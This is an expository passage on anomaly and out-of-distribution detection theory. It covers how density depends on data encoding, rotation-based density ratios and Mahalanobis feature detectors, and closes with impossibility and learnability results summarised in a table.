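Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density is a poor guide to anomalies, because it depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 4 centimetres. The density is 0.25 for every length, so a tile of side 3 looks as normal as one of side 1. If an engineer records areas instead, the density becomes $0.25/(2 \times \text{side})$, which is 0.125 for the smaller tile and 0.042 for the larger one. The larger tile now looks a third as likely as the smaller one, although the tiles are the same.

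In general, if a reversible function $f$ re-encodes the data, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable $f$ can give the inputs almost any ranking by density by changing only one coordinate. If the inputs have at least two coordinates, another $f$ can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also use the density.

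Their example with ordinary colours works without an unusual encoding. Almost all pixels are black, in many slightly different shades, and a few are white, in nearly the same shade. The white pixels are rare but concentrated in a small region of colour space, so they have the same density as the black ones. A density-based detector flags only an even rarer dark grey, which a person would hardly notice.

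Zhang and colleagues reply that no re-encoding can give an impossible input a positive density. If anomalies never occur in the normal data, a perfect model will always separate them from normal data. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise in the normal data makes every image possible. The reply is also of little practical help, because the density models in use give every image a positive density.

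### Whether auxiliary tasks avoid the problem

Reconstruction error depends on the encoding too. Suppose a model reconstructs a square tile of side 1 as side 1.5, and one of side 3 as side 3.3. The smaller tile has the larger error in length, 0.5 against 0.3. But the errors in area are 1.25 and 1.89, so the larger tile looks more anomalous. Replacing squared error with a perceptual distance can also change which input looks more anomalous. In random network distillation, the encoding affects which inputs count as close together, and therefore how well the predictor can copy the target.

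Tasks with a short list of possible answers are different. An ideal classifier gives each rotation the same probability whichever reversible encoding the program uses for the images. Bayes' theorem shows what its score means. If $p$ is the density of normal images and $R_s(x)$ is the image $x$ turned by $s$ degrees, the ideal classifier gives the correct rotation a probability of

$$\frac{p(x)}{\sum_{s} p\big(R_s(x)\big)}.$$

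This is a density ratio, like Ren and colleagues' score, with rotated copies of the normal images as the background. An image of a house number is just as smooth upside down, so any extra density it gets for being simple appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that density ratios do not change with the encoding, but that someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to a guess about the anomalies. In the rotation task, choosing the transformation amounts to a similar guess. The formula also describes the classifier only on images that could be rotated normal images. On other images, the classifier's outputs depend on its design, and the encoding can affect them again.

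### Density in a network's features

Many recent detectors estimate the density of a network's features instead of pixels. The Mahalanobis distance is an example, because it ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian density would. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared this distance with reconstruction error in 2025 and found that neither was better in general.

Combining the two kinds of evidence can work better than density alone. Suresh and colleagues' energy score for language models has two parts that resemble the two sums in probabilistic principal component analysis, and it detected typos better than the Mahalanobis distance did.

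However, using features does not remove the need to know something about the anomalies. Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and limited the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best revealed a given collection of anomalies. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made others harder to detect, and an engineer with only normal data cannot tell which directions to keep.

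### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that every detector does no better than chance against some anomalies. In their simplest example, normal points come from a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Anomalies come from the same Gaussian, but the sign of the second coordinate is changed to match the first. This doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so normal points and anomalies have the same distribution of densities, and a detector that scores points by density gets an AUROC of 0.5. A detector could check the signs instead, but it would then miss anomalies that differ in other ways.

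The same argument applies to auxiliary tasks. A broken camera that replays old frames sends only normal images. If their scores have the same distribution as those of new frames, no detector that scores one image at a time will do better than chance. Comparing successive frames would reveal the fault at once.

Zhang and colleagues also show that if an anomalous source can produce inputs that could also occur in normal data, no detector is perfect, and an imperfect density model can detect anomalies better than the true density. They treated one Glow model as the true source of normal images and trained a second, imperfect model on its output. With photographs of faces as anomalies, the true density gave an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect model 0.98.

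Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether a learning algorithm can approach the best achievable error as it receives more normal data, whatever the anomalies are. It cannot if normal and anomalous inputs may overlap. Under some conditions, it cannot even if they never overlap. One condition is that the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet this condition.

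For fully connected networks, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the problem is learnable for some network size exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but an image of the size used in CIFAR-10 has $256^{3072}$ possible versions, so the theorem guarantees little for a training set of 50,000. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors.

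Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the restriction on the classifiers and let the algorithm decide how much data to collect. Even then, having no overlap between normal and anomalous inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many normal distributions. Learning becomes possible if anomalies always lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from the normal data, or if the two kinds of input do not overlap and one of their densities is sufficiently smooth.

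| Source | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The detector scores single inputs, different inputs share a score, and anomalies can have any distribution | Some anomalies defeat the detector completely |
| Fang and colleagues | Normal and anomalous inputs may overlap | No algorithm learns to detect all anomalies as well as possible |
| Fang and colleagues | No overlap, finite VC dimension, some classifier can reject any given input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept | The same |
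| Garov and Chaudhuri | No overlap, any classifier | The same, even with no fixed limit on the amount of data |
| Garov and Chaudhuri | A gap of more than a known $\tau$ | Learning is possible |

If the gap is known, a simple rule can accept any input within $\tau$ of some training example and flag the rest. This rule never misses an anomaly, and false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But it may need an enormous training set. If normal inputs can lie anywhere in a cube with sides of $10\tau$, covering the cube takes at least $5^d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which is almost 10 million for $d = 10$. The rule also depends on how inputs are encoded, because it requires a distance between them.
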